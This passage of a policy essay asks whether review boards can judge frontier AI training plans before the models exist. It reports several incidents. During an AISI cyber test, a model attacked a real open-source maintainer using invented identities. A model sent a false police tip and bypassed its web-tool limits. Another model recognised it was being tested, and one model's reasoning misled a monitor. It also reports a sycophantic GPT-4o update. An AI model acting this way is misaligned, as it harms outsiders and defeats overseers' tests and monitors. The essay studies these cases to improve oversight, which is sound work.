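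Those 18 models already existed, so ranking them is not forecasting. Two of Patel and colleagues' other experiments are closer to what a board needs. In one, they used models of 4 to 90 million parameters to predict which of 25 training datasets would produce the best billion-parameter model, and ordered more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly. In the other, they took a 7-billion-parameter model after 80,000 training steps and forecast its scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss.

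An error of 2.4 points would be small enough for most purposes, but the long-range forecast came from a single model on fairly easy multiple-choice tests. The researchers haven't tested the method on agentic tasks, such as cyberattacks, where a model takes many actions by itself. The method also needs a worked solution, so somebody has to name the dangerous task and show how to do it.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model can perform after post-training, given the amount of computing power (compute) used in pre-training. They measured compute in arithmetic operations and gathered scores for about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. At each level of compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models would beat, which they call the capability boundary. At 10^24 operations,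 the boundary was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a test of hard mathematics.

A boundary suits a cautious board because it describes the performance a model could reach rather than average performance. To see whether boundaries hold over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models falling under the boundary was within two percentage points of the expected share.

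Using parameter count in place of compute, the researchers estimated that the mathematics boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% for the earliest models in their data to 94% for the latest. A board that had treated the early figure as a ceiling would have badly underestimated later models. Carrying out cyberattacks is probably more like solving hard mathematics problems than like taking the knowledge tests whose boundaries stayed stable.

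Most of the 7,000 were open models. Zhang and colleagues also looked at closed frontier models whose compute they knew, mainly on one science test, and found that the same type of curve fitted about as well as a more flexible one. But they checked boundaries only against later models within the range of compute that the earlier models covered, and new frontier models often exceed that range.

### Why compute has become a weaker guide

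The mathematics scores changed at a fixed model size, so something other than size caused the change. The main candidates are post-training and better algorithms. Either can make a model more capable without changing the pre-training compute that a protocol would state.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers set common limits, based partly on pre-training loss, and not cross them until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but pre-training loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training.

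*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Citing Kaplan's data, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

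In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that existing pre-trained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, the most important protocol might involve no new pre-training. They also show how easily a developer could manipulate a loss figure. A model that never gives the letter Z any probability has infinite perplexity, however capable it is otherwise. They expect that people would notice a trick this crude, but worry about subtler ones.

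Better algorithms cause a similar problem. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, although compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), quotes Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26 as its threshold. A board that used this threshold to choose which protocols to review could miss some of the most capable models.

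Small experiments can also mislead researchers about how much an algorithm will help at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes improvements that help little or even do harm in small runs but become more valuable as compute grows. In an invented example, a new design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer who tested it only in the small run would underestimate the larger model's capabilities.

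Trends in capability over time avoid some of these problems, since they include every source of progress, but the rate of progress can change. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. The best score on that index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, so a forecast made in early 2024 by extending the trend would have been too low. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length and with more use of reinforcement learning. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the group found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of the four measures it examined.

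### Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at attacking software that the company limited who could use it. The model is probably the best test case so far for whether anyone could have forecast a dangerous skill in a frontier model.

Anthropic described its new model's benchmark scores as a "striking leap" over those of its previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The company's researchers were most concerned about exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a flaw in software to make it do something it shouldn't. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could combine the parts of an exploit into a complete attack, and calls its ability a step-change.

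The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. It was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

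The results were better still a month later. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes AISI as saying that a newer checkpoint finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. Both checkpoints were called "Mythos Preview", so a forecast would have needed to specify which one it covered.

How far this exceeded expectations depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model develops exploits. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

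On this estimate, a forecaster extending the trend would have expected exploit skills like these in about November 2026 instead of April. Getting only the date wrong is still a serious error for a board, which might have approved a model on the understanding that its developer had until the autumn to prepare safeguards.

Epoch AI found the evidence much less clear for discovering flaws than for exploiting them. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use to organisations checking their software, so they may have found more flaws because they were looking harder. Mythos Preview reported one minor vulnerability and four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that several AI scanners had already examined. Earlier models were apparently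 already good at finding flaws.

All these estimates depend on a scale that researchers chose. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does, so whether a model is a big leap or a small step depends partly on the measure. A lead of seven months is easier to interpret than a lead of seven points, but it still comes from a line fitted to such scores. The scores may also become less informative, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

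Whether a board could have foreseen the model's security skills from the protocol also depends on where those skills came from. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. If so, a protocol could have accurately listed every training task without mentioning cyberattacks.

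A rival explanation, which is speculation from outside the company, is that Anthropic did use reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. They would suit the method very well, because there is a huge amount of software to practise on and checking automatically whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. The model also seems to have improved more in cyber skills than in most other areas, and sharp gains in one area often come from training aimed at it. If so, a protocol that described the training honestly would have listed the cyberattacks, and a board would have had an obvious reason to ask about them.

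Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, so its statement deserves more weight than a guess based on the pattern of scores. But the two explanations are more similar than they seem, because a programmer has to find the flaws in software before repairing them, and a model that learns to do this also learns much of what an attacker needs. An adviser could have told a board in 2025 that heavy training in coding would probably improve cyber skills, but nobody has shown that an adviser could have predicted the size of the improvement.

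On either account, this kind of danger was foreseeable. AISI had been tracking cyber skills since 2023 and had watched them grow from almost nothing. Mythos Preview therefore supports a weaker version of premise 2, not the strongest one, in which abilities appear with no warning. The weaker version is still a problem for advance review, because a board reading the plan could have expected better cyber skills without knowing whether the finished model would be slightly better than the last one or good enough to take over a small company's network.

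### From a skill to a harm

Even if a board had an accurate forecast of a model's skills, it would still have to estimate what people would do with those skills, and test scores can be a poor guide to that.

The best experiment on this question comes from biology. AI models do well on written biology tests, raising fears that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. The tasks were harmless but resembled the steps for building a virus from genetic material. About 5% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

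AI may still help. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and its estimate of AI's effect on a typical task ranged from slightly lowering the success rate to more than doubling it. The models also dated from mid-2025 and are now well out of date. But the result does show that a high score on a biology test doesn't translate directly into success in the laboratory, probably because the work takes manual practice and the ability to notice what has gone wrong.

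Cyberattacks require no physical work, so the gap between a model's skill and the harm it causes may be narrower for them, but it still exists. AISI tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks that had no defenders watching them and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so AISI says it can't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The harm also depends on who gets access to the model first. Attackers could use it to break into systems, but the companies to which Anthropic gave access used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Even if a review board had known the model's exact test scores a year in advance, it could not have worked out from them whether break-ins would increase or decrease.

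## Harms that appear only in testing or use

Premise 3 is that important harms depend on capabilities or conditions of use that appear after approval. Even a perfect forecast of a model's skills would not solve this problem, because a model may do harm only in situations it doesn't encounter until late in testing or after release. Developers test models partly to find such harms early, and a board reading a protocol would want to know how much the planned tests could reveal.

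### Rare failures

Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one conversation per million, and testers try it in 10,000 conversations like those it will have with the public. The testers have about a 1% chance of seeing the failure (1 − 0.999999^10,000). If the public then has 100 million conversations a day with it, the failure will happen about 100 times a day.

Testers who see no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would make such a run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* tests with no failures, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three."

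| Number of tests | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure | Highest failure rate still plausible if every test is clean | Daily failures at that rate, in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3 in 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

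After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer still can't rule out 30,000 failures a day. A board could work this out before training starts, since it needs only the number of planned tests and a guess at how many people will use the model.

The rule also favors the developer because it assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use and that somebody notices every failure. If graders notice only half the failures, the limit doubles to about 6/*n*.

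Harmful behaviour can be so rare that even a large test would probably miss it. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the rate of clearly dishonest behaviour in the company's monitoring as below 2 in a million of the model's outputs. A random sample of 10,000 outputs would have at most a 2% chance of including an example.

Testers can find rare failures with far fewer tests than random sampling requires, but only if they first think of the situation in which the failures occur. Suppose that a failure occurs in one in a million conversations, always in one type of situation that comes up in 1 conversation in 10,000. Within that situation the failure rate is 1 in 100, so 300 tests of it have the same 95% chance of revealing the problem as 3 million tests of ordinary conversations.

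In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. To find out how often this had happened, it scanned about 481 million records of its models' work. The first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found four incidents involving seven runs, or about one run in 69 million.

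The behaviour was probably rare in the records mainly because the conditions for it were rare. Anthropic built a simulated exercise resembling the worst incident, in which the model could succeed only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. A dozen runs of such an exercise would almost certainly have revealed the behaviour.

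### Long tasks, new tools and later changes

Short tests can miss failures that are common in long tasks. If a model has a 0.1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, it will make at least one in about 1% of 10-step tasks but in about 63% of 1,000-step tasks. In practice the steps aren't independent, because a model works from a record of what it has already done, so an early mistake can lead to others. Short tests can also miss failures in long conversations. A tester who asks one question doesn't see the model's hundredth reply to somebody who has been upset all evening.

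Long tasks also take a long time to test. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour review for behaviour contrary to the developer's intentions before using it more widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, and that long tasks on a network were hard to test quickly. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Testers can get more results in a day by running many copies at once, but they can't complete a 34-hour run during a 24-hour review.

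A new tool can turn a harmless mistake into a harmful one. A model that can only output text might write a false report to the police, but someone would have to send it. Once the developer connects the same model to a web browser, the model can send the report itself, even if its skills have not changed.

Other people can also change a model after its developer has finished testing it. In October 2026 AISI published a study of protein models that anyone can download. Filtering the pre-training data worked as a safeguard, but the protection did not necessarily survive further training. An ethics board could review each change by the developer as an amendment. It could not review changes made by a stranger who downloads the model and retrains it, though it could have refused to let the developer release the model for download.

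### Effects of mass use

Some effects barely exist until many people use the same system. Human advisers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out across a population. If one model advises everyone, a slight bias in its advice pushes everyone in the same direction. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, and acknowledges that a single default personality could not suit all of them.

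Suppose an overly encouraging model leads one in 10,000 users to make a rash decision each week. A trial with 1,000 volunteers would most likely show nothing, but 500 million users would make 50,000 extra rash decisions a week. Even in a large trial, nobody could tell from one person's decision whether the model had caused it, so researchers would need a comparison group, which is hard to find once most people are using the product.

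### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. With the April 2025 update, the company wanted to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says each change had looked beneficial on its own.

One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward can encourage sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

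OpenAI then ran automated tests on the update, including tests of behaviour, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Those given the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, reported that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

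OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update. It released the update between Thursday 24 April and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made it clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

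OpenAI had known about the general risk well before the launch. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, so the people who made the decision had only a vague unease to weigh against favourable numbers.

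A larger A/B test might not have helped, because the test measured whether people liked the model, and flattery makes people like it. The thumbs-up reward had the same weakness. With ten times as many users, OpenAI would probably have got the same misleading result with more confidence.

A better plan for the update probably would have helped. A reviewer who had read the Model Spec could have asked how OpenAI would test for sycophancy, and a plan could have let the expert testers' doubts block the launch. OpenAI adopted both measures afterwards. Sycophancy was a known harm that nobody had measured, much like the harms Stanford's panellists found missing from research proposals.

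A board that approved GPT-4o before training would have been in a much worse position. It could have asked for a sycophancy test, but it could not have known which changes OpenAI would combine a year after the model's launch. OpenAI also says that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice was less noticeable a year earlier. Premise 3 therefore holds for a single approval at the start, but the April update was a planned change, and someone could have reviewed it with most of the relevant facts available.

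### The AI Security Institute's cyber test

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it used to measure models' hacking skills. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all, and asked each to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the models access to the open internet so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. Both choices were standard in its cyber testing because it wanted to see the most a model could do.

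OpenAI had given a public warning on 21 July, when it disclosed a security incident that AISI later compared to its own, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Between 25 and 28 July, during AISI's cyber test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. One copy of a model also left messages and accounts online that later copies found and used, which a test of a single run could not show.

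Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving its systems, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. The tenth run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people outside the institute being vigilant. It has since searched about 40,000 records of older tests for similar behaviour.

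Anthropic disclosed the first three of its four incidents on 30 July, two days after AISI discovered the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had given the model internet access deliberately, while in Anthropic's tests a mistake in an outside partner's set-up had left the connection open. When AISI ran its test, neither organisation knew that a Claude model had broken into real systems six months earlier, in January. Anthropic found this fourth incident only in August.

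At first it was unclear whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise, because its notes called the people it was targeting "personas". To investigate, AISI's researchers restarted the task from just before the model submitted the code, this time in a simulation with no internet connection. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which AISI released in October alongside Anthropic's assessment.

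On a long task, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

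The model's mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated does not fully explain what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often gave bad reasons for this belief. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The bad reasons always supported the conclusion that allowed the model to carry on. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, but they had little information about the training and call their evidence indirect.

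The test plan could have prevented most of the danger. AISI decided before the first run to allow internet access and omit filters, and a protocol could have stated both choices. The protocol could also have required someone to monitor the runs live and check that the task was solvable. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the model to treat the task as impossible within the rules. AISI writes that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

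A reviewer could have asked which outsiders the model could reach, even without predicting the attack on the software project. But a board might not have asked, because the set-up was common practice, AISI did not expect behaviour this severe, and a stricter test would have revealed less about what real attackers could do. A board that followed section 46.111 literally might also have ignored the maintainer, who was not a subject of the research.

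This case therefore supports only part of premise 3. Nobody knew at the start how Mythos 5 would behave, but the conditions that let it reach strangers were already in place. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Models that recognise a test

AISI's investigation also encountered evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The rule of three assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, any number of clean results could fail to predict how it behaves in use.

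To find out how common the July behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. These results may overstate the improvement, because the newer Claude models also raised the possibility that the scenario was testing their conduct much more often. Mythos 5 did so in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered correctly 45% of the time.

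The newer models may have better values, or they may be better at noticing tests. The researchers say they cannot tell how much each contributed to the fall. Even if Opus 5.5 behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, its 300 clean runs are only enough to conclude that its failure rate in such scenarios is below about 1%.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes nothing around it is real may attack because it thinks nobody can get hurt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. It might have been more careful on the real internet, but it still broke the rules of the exercise, even if everything in it was fake.

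Mythos 5 had made the opposite mistake in July, when it described real people as simulated. Such mistakes also happen outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models reasoned that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of a sample of their internal work. A model's claim that its surroundings are fake is therefore weak evidence that they are, and the researchers recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model makes that claim.

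A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested an automated system that reads a model's reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the company's Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the system to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

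Better tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) described tests that models could not reliably tell apart from real use, but the result covered only particular models in one type of scenario. When AISI later tested whether Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research, neither did so spontaneously, but the institute could not rule out that they were behaving differently because they recognised a test.

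A protocol could require realistic tests and a report on how often the model seemed to recognise them as tests, but it could not guarantee that the tests would be realistic enough to go unrecognised by the finished model, because nobody can forecast well how good a model will be at recognising tests.

### False forms and other actions on real websites

Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal effect and were much less serious than the earlier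 break-ins.

The best-known case began in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched a description, and left the name and contact fields empty. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) identifies the department as Philadelphia's. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

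Any model that can fill in a form and has a live connection to a police website could have done what Haiku 4.5 did. Even a perfect forecast of the model's abilities would therefore have added little to what a board could have worked out from the set-up. The harm was small, but a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion onto an innocent person.

As at AISI, the testing itself created much of the danger. A model that acts on the live internet during a test can immediately affect outsiders who haven't agreed to take part, even though people usually think of testing as a way to find problems before they affect anyone. Some of Anthropic's cases arose while its staff were using Claude for their work. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal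 evaluations.

The company could have written that restriction into the test plan. Its testers could have used copies of websites, or let the model read live pages but not submit anything. Either safeguard would have stopped the false tip even if nobody had foreseen it. However, the tests would have been less realistic, and a model might recognise them as tests more easily.

A plan would have helped less with the two-month delay unless it had also required someone to check what the model was sending. For example, OHRP recommends reporting an unanticipated problem within two weeks, but that period starts only when the researchers learn of the problem.

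## What a plan can bind when the results are unknown

A board could have banned live internet access without predicting either the false police tip or the attack on the open-source maintainer, and the ban would have prevented both. This is the main objection to premise 1, which holds that a board can protect people only from outcomes that the plan lets it consider. A board that can't tell what will go wrong may still be able to limit how far the damage spreads and make sure somebody can stop it.

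### Safeguards that need no forecast

The simplest of these safeguards is containment, which keeps a model away from anything it could damage and keeps outsiders away from the model. Developers can test a model on machines with no outside connection and guard its weights, the parameter files a thief would need to run a copy. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), strong security for the weights would plausibly help against many dangers, including some nobody has thought of yet. Biosafety committees rely on the same principle, since a sealed laboratory can hold a virus even if nobody knows what it does.

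A cap limits how large a model is or how many people can use it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggest avoiding large jumps in capability by limiting each new model to some multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe, with an allowance for better algorithms. Such a rule might look like this:

*C* × *e* ≤ *k* × *C*_safe

Here *C* is the new model's training compute, *C*_safe is the safe model's, *e* is how many times more efficient training has become since the safe model was trained, and *k* is the largest jump the board will allow. If the safe model took 10^26 operations, training has become twice as efficient and the board allows a fourfold jump, the new model can use up to 2 × 10^26 operations. The board can set this limit without knowing what the larger model will be able to do, but it has to estimate *e*, and small experiments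 can underestimate how much a new algorithm helps at scale. If training has actually become four times as efficient, the same run is an eightfold jump.

The effect of a cap on access is easier to calculate. By the rule of three, a model that has passed 100,000 tests without a serious failure could still fail up to 3,000 times a day in 100 million conversations. If the developer permits only 200,000 conversations a day for the first 60 days, that limit falls to six a day, or 360 in total. The cap does not make any one failure less serious, though, and a single break-in at a hospital could do great harm.

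A plan can also require measurements without predicting their results. Anderljung and colleagues propose a light risk assessment about every three months after release, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model. The South Korean company Naver has a similar rule, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of 12 companies' policies by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. Naver aims to test its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. OpenAI's policy treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better tools or prompts may bring out more.

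Measurements protect people only if someone acts on them. A stopping rule, which clinical trials often use in statistical form, could require a halt if, for example, a model contacts any computer outside the test network. The rule applies whatever the model was trying to do, but it takes effect only after something has happened. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. A developer can evidently halt partway through its work, but a stopping rule based on outside contact would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, whereas containment might have prevented the breach.

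Someone also needs the authority to stop the work. Under OpenAI's policy, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee decides whether to release a model and can accept the remaining risk. An IRB has more power, because the institution's officials cannot override its refusal. A protocol for a frontier model could name someone outside the product team who can stop the run, and could require another person's agreement to restart it.

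Finally, a plan can provide for withdrawing a model after release. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to have the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice, and to avoid uses in which a sudden withdrawal would be dangerous. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in about a day, but it could not have done so if users had held their own copies. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

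### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment, often called an if-then commitment, ties a required response to a measurement. If a model can do X, Y must be in place, and if Y isn't ready, the developer delays release or stops development. The board doesn't need to know when a model will be able to do X, or whether one ever will.

The Carnegie Endowment gives an example about chemical and biological weapons. The condition, or tripwire, is that a model's advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person probably has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. Once a model crosses the tripwire, its developer can release it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and can store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely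 to obtain the weights. A developer that can't meet these requirements should not even keep the model.

Nobody can directly test whether a model has crossed this tripwire, because that would mean asking people to build the weapon. Testers use easier substitutes, such as harmless laboratory tasks or written questions. A model that fails these probably hasn't crossed the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not have. Developers can leave a buffer by making the safeguards compulsory when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire.

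By METR's count, nine of the 12 company policies in December 2025 set capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Some of the conditions are much firmer than others. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, while Amazon promises only to withhold the model from release. xAI will release a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions and is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. METR counts NVIDIA as having a condition because its policy mentions having ways to pause development "when necessary".

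The figure of eight therefore overstates how many companies had agreed to stop at a definite point. It is also out of date, because METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic later dropped its commitment to pause, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) then took effect in July 2026.

The most useful clause for a board to copy may be one from Magic, a company that develops coding models. If Magic's models pass a set score on a coding benchmark before the company has built adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, it will halt development until the tests are ready. Most conditional commitments depend on somebody having a test result to act on, but Magic's also applies when nobody has one.

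### A protocol for a hypothetical training run

The table below is a one-page protocol that a developer might send to a board before pre-training. An entry is "predictable" if the developer can state or forecast it fairly accurately, and "bounded" if nobody can predict the result but the plan limits the damage. It is "blank" if neither is true.

| Entry | What the protocol contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
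| Size | 1 trillion parameters, 33 trillion tokens, 2 × 10^26 operations | Predictable |
| Pre-training loss | A forecast from smaller runs, with a range | Predictable |
| Training tasks | Coding, mathematics and office work | Predictable |
| Power to halt | The head of safety can stop the work, and only the company's directors can restart it | Predictable |
| Skill at cyberattacks | No forecast. Testers check four times during pre-training and after each round of post-training. If the model completes a simulated attack on a company network, it stays on isolated machines until outside testers have failed to defeat its safeguards | Unpredictable but bounded |
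| Conduct in tests | No live internet. Staff watch every run and stop it if the model leaves the permitted network | Unpredictable but bounded |
| Theft | The weights stay on an isolated network that 12 people can enter | Unpredictable but bounded |
| First users | 500 employees for 30 days, then 20,000 customers for 60 days, with ten conversations each per day | Unpredictable but bounded |
| Dangerous skills that nobody has listed | Nothing | Blank |
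| Later updates and new tools | "As needed" | Blank |
| Use by the general public | "A wide range of purposes" | Blank |

The predictable entries mostly describe what the developer will do, and the board can learn little from them about how dangerous the model will be. Most of the protection comes from the bounded entries. These could still fail, since a tired employee might miss something in a log, but they don't depend on anyone correctly predicting how good the model will be at breaking into networks.

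The board could close one gap in the plan by requiring every update to pass the same tests as the original model. The isolated machines and the limit on customers also apply to skills that nobody has listed, which narrows that gap, but these limits on access end after 90 days. The board could extend them indefinitely, which would amount to refusing a general release, or let them expire on a date it chose before anyone had seen the model. It could also approve only the first 90 days and make a new decision then, but that would be staged review.

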